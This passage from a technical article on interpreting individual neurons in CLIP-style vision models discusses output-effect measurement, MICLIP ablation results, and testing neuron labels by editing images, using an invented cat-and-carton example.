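If brown parcel tape activates a neuron, and the neuron raises the classifier's score for "carton", then "tape" describes what activates the neuron and "carton" describes how it affects the output. Oikarinen and colleagues regard these as separate questions that may need separate labels.

Disabling a neuron can understate its effect on the output, because other parts of the network can make up for the loss. Gandelsman and colleagues avoided this problem in CLIP by measuring the effect along one route, in which a neuron adds to the tokens for the image's patches and later attention layers pass some of that contribution to the final embedding. The effect is large when the neuron is active on a patch and the later layers attend to that patch. When they replaced these effects with their averages for all neurons in one layer, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 29.6%.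 Replacing the activations with their averages reduced it only to 52.3%, because later layers partly compensated for the change.

For any one neuron, the effect was significant on fewer than 2% of images, so activity alone is a weak sign that a neuron matters for a given image.

One neuron may also have several effects. Bu and Gandelsman (2025) found in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* that describing each neuron's effect by a single direction cut a ResNet-based CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%. Using a separate direction for each combination of neuron and attention head did not lower accuracy. For example, one neuron responds to butterflies in general, but its effect through one head relates mostly to butterflies on clothing.

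MICLIP combines both kinds of evidence by learning from the input image and the network's prediction together. To test it, Shi and colleagues chose the five neurons closest to each ImageNet class, doubled their activations or set them to zero, and measured the change in accuracy. In ResNet-50, doubling raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and zeroing lowered it by 17.2. For neurons chosen by CLIP-Dissect, doubling raised accuracy by 3.1 points and zeroing lowered it by 12.3. In the vision transformer, changing five sparse autoencoder features affected accuracy, but changing five neurons made almost no difference with either method.

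The predictions account for much of the gain. A version trained on predictions alone did slightly better than the full method in ResNet-50. But on texture categories it wasn't trained on, doubling the neurons it chose in CLIP lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on average, so the input images seem to help with unfamiliar concepts. The test shows that the chosen neurons influence a class, but not which part of a photograph activates them.

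### Editing the image

The most direct way to test a label is to change one thing in the photograph and measure the neuron again. For example, a neuron labelled "carton" might have the value 10 on a photograph of a cat in a carton. An image-editing model can remove the cat and fill the gap with cardboard, or replace the carton with a basket and keep the cat. A third edit, which repaints a patch of wall of similar size, shows how much the editing itself affects the network.

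| Edit | Activation | Drop | Drop beyond the wall edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | – | – |
| Repaint part of the wall | 9.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Remove the cat | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Replace the carton with a basket | 1.0 | 9.0 | 8.8 |

With these invented values, "carton" is right and the cat is a confounder. If both edits had caused a large drop, the neuron would respond strongly only to the combination, and neither word alone would be a correct label. The test works even if cats and cartons always appear together in the probing set, a case where no measure based on unedited photographs can tell which one the neuron responds to.

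Removing the cat exposes cardboard that it hid, which could raise the activation and conceal a real effect of the cat. A basket shares some properties with a carton, so replacing the carton with a suitcase, a metal tub and a brown cushion in turn would show whether the shape, the material or the colour matters. A person should check the edited pictures, because using CLIP to confirm that the cat is gone would bring back the problem of shared errors. Reading the neuron's value before the activation function also helps, because many networks use a function that sets all negative values to zero, which hides any further suppression.

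CoSy compares newly generated pictures with unedited photographs, so it doesn't include this test. Hesse and colleagues come closer, because they alter a photograph and measure the same neuron again. But they add patches rather than remove the suspected cause, and the neurons in that experiment have no CLIP-derived labels. Hesse and colleagues suggest more realistic interventions, such as generating counterfactual images, for future work.
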